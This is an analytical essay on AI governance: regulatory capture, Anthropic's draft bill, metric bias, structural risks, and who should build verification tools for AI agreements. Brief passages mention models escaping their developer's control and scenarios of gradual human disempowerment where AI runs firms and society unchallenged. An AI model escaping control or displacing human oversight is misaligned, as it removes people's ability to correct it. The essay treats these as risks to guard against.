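In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which banks estimated the capital they would need for identical hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified trading portfolio, their estimates ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. In a separate exercise on loans, the committee found that differences in modelling could move a bank's reported capital ratio up to two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks were within one point.

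These differences don't prove that the banks were cheating. Some came from national supervisors' decisions, and defaults by large borrowers are so rare that honest modellers can disagree about how likely they are. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found stronger evidence of bias in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), a study of loans by German banks. The banks' models underestimated how many borrowers would default. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans under the model-based rules, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models implied.

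In 2017 the committee agreed on a floor. Once it is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives, whatever its models show:

capital = 8% × the larger of (model result, 0.725 × standard result)

The bank in the example would need €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion. An optimistic model can still lower its requirement, but by at most 27.5% of the standard requirement.

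The floor makes capital requirements less accurate. If one bank's loans should have a risk weight of 40% and another's should have 70%, both banks need the same capital under the floor, so the safer bank can take more risk without needing more capital. The committee accepted some loss of accuracy to limit how far a biased model could lower a bank's capital requirement.

An agreement to slow AI development could use the same idea. In the compute accounts that Dean and Larsen propose, the company classifies its own research projects. A regulator could count at least a fixed share of the compute that the company can't show was used to serve customers as capabilities research, however the company labels it. This would be unfair to a company that really did mostly safety research, but it would limit what any company could gain by relabelling.

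### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff. Boeing employees in this role worked on the 737 MAX, whose new MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and an international panel later found that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked.

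A congressional investigation later cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with this role had perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing throughout, but it depended on the company to tell it which changes deserved attention. An AI regulator could easily be in the same position if developers' own staff decide which experiments or models to mention.

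### Whether the pacing statement was an attempt at capture

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, may raise the suspicion that leading developers want rules that protect their lead. These companies often face this charge when they call for regulation. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of "regulatory capture".

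A competing letter raised the concern about competition four days before the pacing statement appeared. Microsoft organised the letter in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. The letter was about restrictions on open models, not pacing, and Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on such models. The 235 signatories also had commercial interests, since they included NVIDIA, which sells chips used to run open models. OpenAI later signed the letter, and its chief scientist signed the pacing statement.

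The pacing statement proposes no licence or threshold, so it contains little that could keep competitors out. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Nolan reports that Wildeford thinks the companies want to be able to slow down later with a third party's support.

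The risk of capture will come later, when somebody designs the limit on research compute. Suppose one company has 100 units and a competitor has 20. If both must cut by 70%, they keep 30 and 6, and the leader still has five times as much. If each may use at most 30, the leader drops to 30 and the competitor keeps its 20. A company could sincerely support slowing AI development and still argue for the version of the limit that preserves its lead.

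### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress is the clearest recent evidence of what a developer wants from regulation. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies but would also limit what the government could do with the results.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, which would not license them. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), they could certify themselves. The companies they evaluate could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Payment by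 the companies need not make evaluations unreliable, but the privately paid laboratories that test cryptographic products for the US government need accreditation, and Anthropic's draft had no equivalent requirement.

Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

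The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

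The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to block a model than under existing law.

Hashim also points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, so the regulator would need a new law to change its tests, even though the company could change its models every few months.

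Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. That bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it includes standards and licensing for evaluators. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, and with ways to handle both models that escape containment and risks from automated AI research.

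Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary decisions. Earlier in 2026 it had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan reports that the administration was restricting models at the time with few rules and little transparency. Asking for a court's approval is a reasonable response. A ban on future standards is harder to justify because it would do little to prevent an arbitrary shutdown.

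A spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). In June, the company had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law (American Bazaar, 2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

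At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. A company trying only to weaken regulation would be unlikely to propose a wait at least four times as long as its own.

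The draft bill fits the fears of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed better than it fits the theory that AI companies want strict rules to exclude competitors. But because the draft leaked, outsiders could find its weaknesses before any member of Congress had introduced it.

### Whether a metric favours the developer that proposed it

Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its models look closer to any limit on pretraining loss. OpenAI's proposal for such a limit would therefore have favoured OpenAI if regulators had ignored this difference.

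Suppose the limit is 0.70 and two companies have equally good models that score 0.76 and 0.72 only because they divide text differently. At the rate OpenAI's loss has been falling in 2026, about 0.156 a year, the first company would reach the limit in about four and a half months and the second in about one and a half. The second would have to stop three months earlier even though its model is no better.

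OpenAI staff quickly replied that this was easy to adjust for. Davidmanheim answers that a good-faith attempt at a common rule shouldn't leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. That seems slightly harsh, since Larsen and colleagues note that Jakub Pachocki's own post acknowledged that companies are hard to compare and that loss misses progress outside pretraining.

That second gap could also favour some developers. The company best at reinforcement learning would lose least, and outsiders can't easily tell which company that is.

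Anthropic's alternative isn't neutral either. Kaplan would rely partly on overall capability scores, which depend on benchmarks. METR has suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If so, an Anthropic model would score lower than an equally capable model from a competitor, and a limit on the score would restrict Anthropic later than its competitors.

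Nothing suggests that either company chose its metric for this reason, but regulators don't need to judge motives. A third party could set the test text and scoring rule before any company submits a score, so that no company could adjust the rule to suit its own position.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, greater transparency, and procedural safeguards. Six safeguards matter most for instruments that developers design, and each can fail.

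| Safeguard | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open specifications | Hidden flaws and dependence on one supplier | Nobody qualified reads them, or they omit the settings the company really uses |
| An independent second implementation | Errors or bias in the maker's version | Both versions follow the same faulty specification |
| Verifiers who choose the samples | A company showing only its best work | The company leaves some work out of the records before the verifier chooses |
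| Public funding | Evaluators who need to please a client | The budget is too small, or a government cuts it when the results are unwelcome |
| Adversarial testing by rivals | Weaknesses the maker missed or ignored | Rivals exaggerate flaws, or stay quiet about rules that suit them all |
| Separating the builder, the operator and the judge | One company controlling the whole process | The judge still needs the builder to explain the results |

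The Basel floor works because the standard method is a second calculation that the banks don't control. FlashProve's two checking programs, by contrast, both come from the team that built the system. Their agreement is good evidence against simple coding mistakes. A checking program that a regulator or competitor wrote from the specification would be better evidence that the specification makes sense.

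Rivals can test a proposal quickly. Kaplan published detailed objections to a loss limit twelve days after Pachocki proposed it. But large developers may not object to a burden that falls only on small ones, so smaller companies and independent researchers need access too.

Boeing built the aircraft, tested it and employed many of the people who approved its design. Anthropic's draft bill would separate these jobs more clearly by having a court decide whether to block a model. But the judge, who would owe no deference to the regulator or the evaluators, would still have to understand the evidence, and the developer could probably afford more expert witnesses than anyone else involved in the case.

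Choosing the samples is probably the best place to start for a regulator with little money. It takes far fewer specialists than writing a second version of a tool, and it removes the easiest way to cheat. It would not have helped the FAA much with MCAS, though, because a random sample of documents is useful only if the reviewer can recognise which document matters.

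## Which structural risks the tools can reach

Even a tool that no company has captured may do little about a structural risk. Most of the tools supply evidence about, for example, whether a rival is holding back or who sent an agent. They will therefore probably help where people lack information, and do much less where people would behave the same way with full information. The table compares six mechanisms behind structural risk.

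| Mechanism | What would have to change | Tools that bear on it | Who must act on the result | What the tools leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing under distrust | Each developer's belief about whether its rivals will hold back | Workload checks, compute accounts, audits | Developers and governments that have agreed on a limit | Work on chips that nobody declared |
| Racing for advantage | What a developer gains by racing alone | The same checks, as grounds for penalties | A regulator, or a state that can retaliate | The wish to win |
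| Diffuse responsibility among many agents | The rules under which agents interact | Agent IDs, delegation records, shared logs | A body that oversees the whole market | Harm from agents that all behave as authorised |
| Erosion of shared knowledge | Whether people can find out where content came from | Watermarks, signed records | Platforms that display labels | Whether the content is true |
| Concentration of power | How much a few organisations control, and whether others can challenge them | Chip registers, compute accounts, audits | Courts, legislatures, competition authorities | The advantages of size |
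| Gradual loss of human influence | How much the economy and the state depend on people | Statistics on AI's share of work and decisions | Legislatures and voters | The pressure to replace people with cheaper AI |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of 272 experts. It lists competitive dynamics, centralisation of power and false information among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm in the next five years. The full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that safeguards on individual models can't resolve structural dynamics.

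### Racing when everyone can see

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people race when they can watch each other. It matched participants in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the participant won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, someone who chose unsafe development half the time faced a 45% chance of a setback.

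People often chose unsafe development even in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. This fits the idea that some races continue even when everyone is well informed.

In a later, exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make them less careful, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. If AI developers react the same way, evidence that rivals are showing restraint could make a race less intense, but evidence of a breach could lead to more breaches. The experiment is only a rough guide to how AI companies would behave, because a setback in it hurt only the participant who took the risk.

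*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that government officials, too, could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. A more precise estimate of that risk would not change the mind of an official who had already accepted it.

### Harms with no single responsible party

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. Its first category is harm for which no single person or organisation is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage.

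The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, which is close to a shared log of agents' actions. It collects data on orders and trades in stocks and options so that the SEC can track instability of this kind (Roland, 2026, *US SEC seeks feedback on stock-trades database*). According to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, the trail cost more than $248 million in 2025. Its 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

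Such a log can help investigators work out what happened and catch rule-breakers, but it can't prevent a crash in which every algorithm does what its owner intended. Exchanges deal with that danger by pausing trading when prices move too fast, which doesn't require knowing who is selling.

Critch and Russell give another example in which harm depends on numbers. A chatbot can suggest a lunch break in Central Park to one person, who has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies suggest it to a million people, the park becomes unbearable. To avoid this, each copy would need to know roughly how many others were giving the same advice. A registry of agent IDs could supply that number, which is a more promising use of IDs here than assigning blame.

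Responsibility is also harder to trace when AI systems create or train one another. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability never settles on anyone when agents start sub-agents or models learn from other models. Delegation records could link a sub-agent to the user who started the chain. Deciding who should answer for bad behavior that one model learned from another would be much harder.

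For these reasons Critch and Russell think that auditing companies one at a time won't be enough. They want one or more institutions to monitor how computing and communications systems interact around the world, partly through auditable reports of how companies use them. The compute accounts that Dean and Larsen propose would be a start. But a count of chip-hours doesn't show whether two companies' systems are making each other's mistakes worse, and no institution yet exists to look for this.

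### Concentration of power

Power can become concentrated without anyone hiding it. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, but publishing a company's share does not reduce it. Experts in the survey blamed concentration on economies of scale in compute, advantages that grow with access to models, and feedback between commercial and political power. That feedback is especially hard to address because the legislature that ought to act may already be under the companies' influence.

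Evidence can still help people challenge what a powerful company does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and whether others can contest decisions. For example, an audit could reveal that a company was keeping its best model for its own use. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. Such a body could see the evidence without the company's permission, which METR needed at Anthropic.

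Efforts to reduce racing can also concentrate power. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 1, a maximum capability of 4 and everyone's capabilities public, the probability of disaster is 23% for two teams and 45% for five. They therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. Mergers would leave fewer organisations in control of a very powerful technology, and the model doesn't include any harm from this.

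### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover by AI. People influence the economy and the state partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has to keep enough of them willing to do so. If AI did most of this work, the government could ignore its citizens more easily, even if elections continued.

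Critch and Russell tell a story about how this might happen in business. Companies adopt AI managers because they are faster and cheaper, and companies that insist on keeping people fall behind. Eventually the automated companies supply one another and no longer need people as workers or customers. Auditors learn little, because the companies leave few records that a person can follow.

More information would not remove the pressure to replace workers with AI. Suppose ten competing companies can each replace 1,000 employees with AI at a fifth of the cost. A manager who fully understands the problem still has to match the other companies' prices. No single company could prevent the change by refusing, which makes this a structural risk in the strict sense.

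Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the change with measures such as AI's share of GDP. They regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process. It may also be hard to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win through efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while still holding the jobs, and employment statistics would not show the loss.

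The military version may be just as hard to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that people might give up authority before anyone detects the decline in their control. It suggests that long-term studies could detect the trend sooner, once researchers define it more clearly.

Some of these scenarios may underestimate people's ability to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In one version, AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them. If people would object, a good early measure could matter a great deal, because they could use it to decide when to object.

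Legislation could also let existing tools address part of the problem. If a law required a person to decide every asylum claim, signed delegation records could help show whether an official had passed the decision to an AI agent, but not whether the official had thought about the claim or just clicked "approve".

### When evidence changes incentives

The history of the ozone layer is a good example of how much tools can do about incentives. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, and their reports indicated that production had ended by 2010. NOAA (2021), the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, reports that by 2013, measurements at remote sites around the world showed the amount of CFC-11 in the air falling more slowly than before. It should have been falling faster, so somebody was probably still making the gas.

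Whoever made the gas presumably knew about the ban and ignored it because doing so was profitable. Scientists reported the increase in emissions in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China. Studies and investigations then led the Chinese government to crack down, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global emissions, which had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year to about 70,000, fell to 52,000 in 2019. Science News' *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer* reports that researchers think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the drop.

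This worked because a rule already existed, the instruments could collect evidence without the factories' cooperation, and a government with power over the factories chose to act. But about five years passed between the first signs and the announcement. Gaps in the monitoring network also left part of the problem unexplained, since eastern China accounted for only about 60% (±30 percentage points) of the later fall.

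An AI agreement would have more trouble meeting these conditions. Secret training leaves no trace in the air, so verifiers need access to chips, cables or people, and no government can force a rival state to grant it. For the gradual loss of human influence, there isn't even a rule to enforce, because a company that replaces its accountants with AI usually breaks no law.

Information can also create problems. It would sometimes have calmed a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if five teams with the same enmity and maximum capability as before learn each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 33% to 45%. A limit on measured capability would also tempt developers to make new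 models look weaker than they are.

Watermarks are a more ordinary exception. They supply information that people lack about where a picture came from, but platforms often fail to show it to them. Missing information is a good reason to try a tool, but the tool will achieve little unless whoever receives the information has the power and a reason to use it.

### Harms the tools can do

Monitoring built for one purpose can become surveillance. Reuel and colleagues worry about this with chips, and the SEC's audit trail shows that the worry is realistic. SEC (2026) asks for comments on whether to change the audit trail rules because of concerns about civil liberties, privacy, cost and cybersecurity. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, SEC commissioner Peirce calls the system "troubled and troubling" and wants a broader rethink of financial surveillance.

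Supporters of monitoring can reply that a better-designed system would collect less data. PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026) reports that the audit trail no longer requires customers' names, addresses, birth years or Social Security numbers. That change came more than a decade after the SEC created the system, so it would be wiser to set such limits at the start. A rule on chips could exempt small users. Critch and Russell cite a 2023 proposal to require reports only on clusters of more than about 1,000 AI chips, which would exempt almost every individual. The exemption would be harder to keep if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous.

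Identity systems can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them steal to get by, and their arrests make the next prediction worse. An agent ID that carried a record of past incidents could start a similar cycle if websites refused a user's agents because of one old complaint and the refusals counted as further evidence against the user.

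Supporters of IDs can answer that anonymity also excludes people, as when a website blocks a whole agent service because of one user. This reply is strong for IDs that distinguish accounts without naming anyone, but weaker for permanent records, which would need an expiry date and a way to appeal.

Verification can also entrench today's leaders if it enforces an agreement that freezes everyone's position. If the United States and China designed the checks together, other countries might have to accept limits they had no part in setting. Reuel and colleagues say that including affected countries in such decisions is mostly a political matter rather than an engineering one.

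Supporters of an agreement can point out that an unrestricted race may concentrate power even more, because the winner could gain an advantage that nobody can challenge. A limit that applied only near the frontier would let smaller developers catch up. But *The Digital Gorilla* warns that spreading power too widely can start a race to the bottom, so the limit would have to apply to those developers too once they reached it.

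A check that covers only declared activity can give false assurance, and this is the danger verifiers could most easily overlook. The official reports on CFC-11 gave this kind of assurance for years. In the assurance game described earlier, a check that few racing companies could pass raised a developer's confidence in its rival from 50% to 90%. If nine in ten racing companies could pass by using undeclared chips, the developer's confidence should rise only to 53%. A developer that mistook the second check for the first would hold back when it had good reason not to.

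Partial checks still make cheating harder, as their defenders argue. A company that can't cheat on its declared chips has to acquire, power and hide others, and every extra person involved might report it. But the verifier should publish how much the check covered along with the result. It also needs at least one source of evidence that doesn't depend on declarations, like the air measurements in the CFC-11 case.

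## Whether developers should build the tools

Most checks on AI need some help from the developer, which controls the chips and physical access to them. By contrast, scientists could measure CFC-11 in the air without the factories' help. A developer that regards structural risk as society's problem might think it has no obligation to help with these checks.

### Who decides and who builds

Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of DeepMind's safety plan partly because the remedy is often a new norm or institution. That reason concerns who should set the rules, and it leaves open who should build the tools for checking compliance. An engineer can believe that only elected politicians should decide speed limits and still make the radar guns that police use to enforce them.

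Some of the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 pacing statement take this position. A GitHub user kept a copy of the signatures and comments from the day the statement appeared (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Dawn Song of Meta wrote that building the capacity to slow AI development is separate from deciding whether to use it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to decide the pace of progress and wants work on verifiable international coordination to start now.

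Writing from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that responsible development includes work on structural risks as well as on safety and security.

So a company may build these tools without claiming any right to set the rules, but it is harder to show that it has a duty to build them. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged responsibility by who ought to lead on a risk, who has the skills and resources to address it, and who helps to cause it. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they gave high responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also expected effort to help. On average, they put the chance that competitive dynamics cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17% if companies and governments carry on as before,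 and about 7% if they make pragmatic efforts to reduce AI risks.

The survey's criteria are useful, though a survey can't establish a duty. A company that helps cause a danger and could easily reduce it needs a good reason for doing nothing.

### Reasons to think they should

Outsiders can invent a power sensor, but they need a company's permission to install it in its data centre or test it at full scale. AI Frontiers makes the good counterargument that companies already log their computing jobs, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so they could give inspectors read-only access to these systems. Developers would then have to give inspectors access but wouldn't have to build much, provided governments accept inspections that intrusive. Governments have often refused such inspections for weapons, and if they refuse them for AI, somebody needs to build tools that reveal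 less.

Another argument for starting early, made in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that some mechanisms need "serial time", meaning that certain steps have to follow one another. Baker and colleagues suggest running pilot programmes, then having world-class experts attack the results, then manufacturing whatever survives. If those steps took one year, one year and two years, governments that waited for a treaty before starting would not have working checks until four years after signing it, and extra money might not speed things up much.

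However, nobody knows yet which agreement governments will want. Amodo, which builds verification tools, says that some of these tools can check only one kind of claim, and asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most. A developer could spend years on a tool for a rule that nobody adopts. This is a good reason to start with instruments that could serve many rules, such as power sensors and network taps, but a much weaker reason to delay building.

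Developers also help cause the race. In a structural risk, by definition, changing one party's behaviour would not have prevented the harm. A company could reasonably use this to excuse not slowing down alone, since it would lose ground while its rivals carried on. But it is a poor excuse for not building verification tools, which cost far less than slowing down and make it easier for everyone to slow down together. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for developing verification prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. Even $50 million would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

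Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help competing companies cooperate on safety: they trust one another, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose little if they cooperate while others cheat, they gain little by cheating, and they all lose a lot if everyone cheats. A tool that exposes cheating quickly can increase trust, limit what a company loses before it learns that a rival has cheated, and shrink the rival's gain. It can't change how much the companies gain if everyone cooperates or lose if everyone cheats.

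Companies will build tools that would be profitable, such as proofs of which model answered a customer, without any duty to do so. A duty therefore matters most for tools that nobody wants to buy. IFP thinks most verification technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop on its own.

### Reasons for doubt

The most obvious objection is that developers have a conflict of interest. Keeping them out of the design would not remove the problem, because their engineers would still know the weak points of their data centres and might keep quiet about them. It is probably safer to have developers publish designs that other people then try to break. The objection is much stronger against letting developers run the checks or interpret the results.

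Another worry is that this work will take people away from misalignment research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic supports putting significant effort into restraint but disagrees with those who want the AI safety community to give up on technical progress and work almost entirely on restraint.

Companies could probably do both, because verification is a small field. According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by optimistic measures. Twenty more would enlarge the field by 40% and would be about 0.4% of Anthropic's staff, going by a LinkedIn count of 5,567 employees that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Losing twenty alignment researchers would hurt a company far more than losing twenty average employees, but the work may not require them, since Baker and colleagues say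 that experience in computer security is especially useful for it. Companies also need their security engineers to protect model weights, so moving some to verification would still take them away from that work.

Verification can also help alignment research by discouraging developers from treating safer methods as a chance to take more risk, as Trager worries they will. Zachary Kenton, who co-wrote the DeepMind plan, commented under the pacing statement that an option to buy time would allow more progress on technical safety.

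A company could also point to its verification work while racing as hard as before. Anthropic released FlashProve three days before METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. This doesn't mean Anthropic was insincere in building FlashProve, and not building it wouldn't have slowed the company down. Outsiders can better judge a company's intentions by whether it uses such tools on its own models and chips, and whether it says in advance what evidence about its rivals would persuade it to slow down.

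The last objection is that engineers may settle political questions without meaning to. Software that sorts a company's computing jobs needs a definition of capabilities research, and a government might adopt the engineers' definition because it is the only one already implemented in working software. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another signatory, warns that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power. Drago takes this as a reason to start early, since a mechanism invented in a crisis is likely to be bad.

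Engineers can leave some of these questions open. For example, a tool can report chip-hours, and a regulator can choose the limit. But software that sorts jobs into categories has to include a definition of each category. A public body should write those definitions, even if a developer's engineers write the code.

### Five jobs with different duties

"Building the tools" covers five jobs, and a developer's conflict of interest matters much more in some than in others.

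| Job | Who is best placed to do it | What a developer should contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the tool | Universities, non-profits, start-ups and developers | Knowledge of how large clusters behave and how somebody might cheat |
| Installing it in the developer's systems | The developer, with outsiders inspecting the work | Most of the labour |
| Funding it | Governments, foundations and developers | Money and hardware, without choosing who receives them |
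| Operating it | Independent inspectors | Access and technical help |
| Judging the results | Regulators, courts and the governments that made the agreement | Evidence and explanations |

Trager distinguishes between checking a system you control and checking one that somebody else controls and may be misrepresenting. Developers do the first every day but have less practice at the second. University researchers can do much of the inventing, as with the neutron test for warheads. A developer can reasonably meet its share of the duty to invent these tools by helping other people's projects.

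Developers' strongest duty is to install the tools, because nobody else can do so without their permission. A company may fear that monitoring will expose its secrets while its rivals reveal nothing. It could install the equipment anyway and keep the readings sealed until its rivals accept similar checks, which would let a later agreement take effect much sooner. But the company would pay for this while others got most of the benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that voluntary action is not enough under such incentives, so governments may have to make installation compulsory.

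Baker and colleagues report that one programme of research on hardware checks received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that a funder announced a further $2 million to $10 million for similar work in 2025. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could give 0.1% of it, or $50 million a year, which is about twelve times the 2024 amount. Someone outside the company should decide who receives the money, because researchers who depend on a company may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

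If a company operated the verification system that monitors it, outsiders would have to take its word that the sensors were working. Independent operators need protection from hackers and from pressure by the company they monitor. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would probably want its own inspectors present.

Somebody has to decide whether an odd power reading amounts to a breach and what should happen next. The accused company has a reason to deny a breach, and its competitors have a reason to allege one. Prakash Murugesan of Meta wrote under the pacing statement that no single private entity should be trusted with the guardrails, and proposed a group of scientists, engineers and government leaders who answer to the public. Such a group could advise on the evidence, while a regulator or court decided on penalties.

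### Public and independent builders

Governments could develop many of the tools themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a project inside one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to develop ways of verifying treaties on powerful AI. Through Los Alamos and Sandia, the department's laboratories have long experience with treaty verification, and they don't sell AI products.

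IFP found that no organisation was responsible for having these tools ready in time. In 2026 it proposed a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. The consortium would decide what the tools need to verify and fund research teams. It would also lend the teams hardware, because a single rack of leading AI equipment can cost more than $3 million, which few university groups could afford. It would also coordinate the building of a data centre where outsiders could verify the work. Separate programmes at the research agencies DARPA and NSF would pay for prototypes and basic science.

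IFP also suggests a contest that would make good use of conflicts of interest:

1. Each team, which could come from a company or a government institute, gets a small cluster that draws less than a megawatt.

2. The teams run real AI workloads and make mock agreements about how they may use their chips.

3. They develop checks and install them on their own clusters, or on one another's if both sides agree.

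4. A team wins a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team broke one.

If a developer designed a weak check, its competitors could win prize money by beating it. The contest could still miss some weaknesses, because a team that hoped to cheat on a real agreement might keep its best trick secret.

IFP thinks government and industry need each other. The government lacks technical expertise in this field, and companies know what would fit the hardware they use. But rival companies may need government leadership to work together closely, and the government can tell them what an international agreement would have to verify. Stephanie Chan of Google noted under the pacing statement that antitrust rules make coordination harder, which is another reason to involve a public body.

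CAISI would need to grow for this. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and says managing a real response to automated AI research would probably take much more. China might also distrust tools from an American-led consortium. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the blogger tomsmilton argues that Britain should build the technology, but China may not see a close American ally as neutral.

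Independent groups have also begun to organise. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop that the Future of Life Institute initiated. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits planned how to prepare verification for future agreements.

Legislation could bring more people into this work. Fortune (2026) published an argument that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, and that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification. The Great American AI Act, another bipartisan bill, builds on a model of independent verification organisations, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner), whose writer helped develop that model. But the FRONTIER Act's evaluators would assess whether companies' safety measures are adequate, so the bill might do little for research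 on chip sensors.

Developers would have a role under any of these plans, even if they only supplied recordings from a working data centre so that others could test sensors.

### What Google says and what it does

Google has already built two tools relevant to structural risks, the SynthID watermark and the Agent2Agent protocol. DeepMind had open-sourced SynthID's text version before Shah and colleagues published the research plan that excluded structural risks. The exclusion therefore did not mean that the company was unwilling to build such tools.

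Neither tool addresses racing, and both have commercial uses, since Google wants people to trust its generated images and wants businesses to connect their agents. The tools show that Google will address some structural risks when it has other reasons to, but they are poor evidence that it would build a tool that might force it to slow down.

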